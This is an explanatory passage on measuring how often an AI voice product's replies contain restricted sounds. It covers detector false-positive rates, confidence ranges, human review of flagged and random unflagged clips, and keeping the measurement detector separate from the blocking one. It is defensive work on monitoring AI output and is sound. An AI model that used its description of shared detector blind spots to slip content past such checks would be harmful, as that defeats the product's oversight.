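If the specificity is 0.995, the false-positive rate is 0.5%. False alarms alone would then account for everything the detector flagged, so the estimated true share is zero. A drop of 0.3 percentage points in specificity therefore lowers the estimate from 3,300 restricted sounds per million replies to none.

A specificity below 0.995 would make the estimate negative, which is impossible for a rate. A negative estimate usually means that the error rates came from different audio than the audio being tested. For example, a developer might have measured the false-positive rate on noisy recordings of people and then applied it to clean synthetic speech.

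The developer therefore needs a precise false-positive rate, which a small test won't provide. Two false alarms in 1,000 harmless clips give a rate of 0.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%. If 0.5% of replies are flagged, the estimated share with restricted sounds could be anywhere from zero to about 0.5%. With 100 false alarms in 50,000 harmless clips, the range for that share narrows to about 0.29% to 0.38%, assuming the recall is accurate.

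Having people listen to the flagged replies avoids much of this uncertainty. Suppose the detector flags 500 of 100,000 replies and listeners confirm 300 of them. At least 0.30% of the replies contain a restricted sound. To estimate how many the detector missed, the listeners also check 5,000 randomly chosen replies that it didn't flag. If they find none, the rate among unflagged replies is probably below 0.06%, so the overall rate is between 0.30% and about 0.36%. The listeners check 5,500 clips instead of 100,000, and the estimate doesn't depend on error rates from another test.

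The detector used for measurement should be different from the one that blocks sounds in the product. If the blocking detector misses a moan, it will usually miss it again when run on the audio that reached the listener, and the slip-through rate will seem close to zero. Even two different detectors can miss the same sounds, so people should always listen to a random sample of the replies that neither one flagged.
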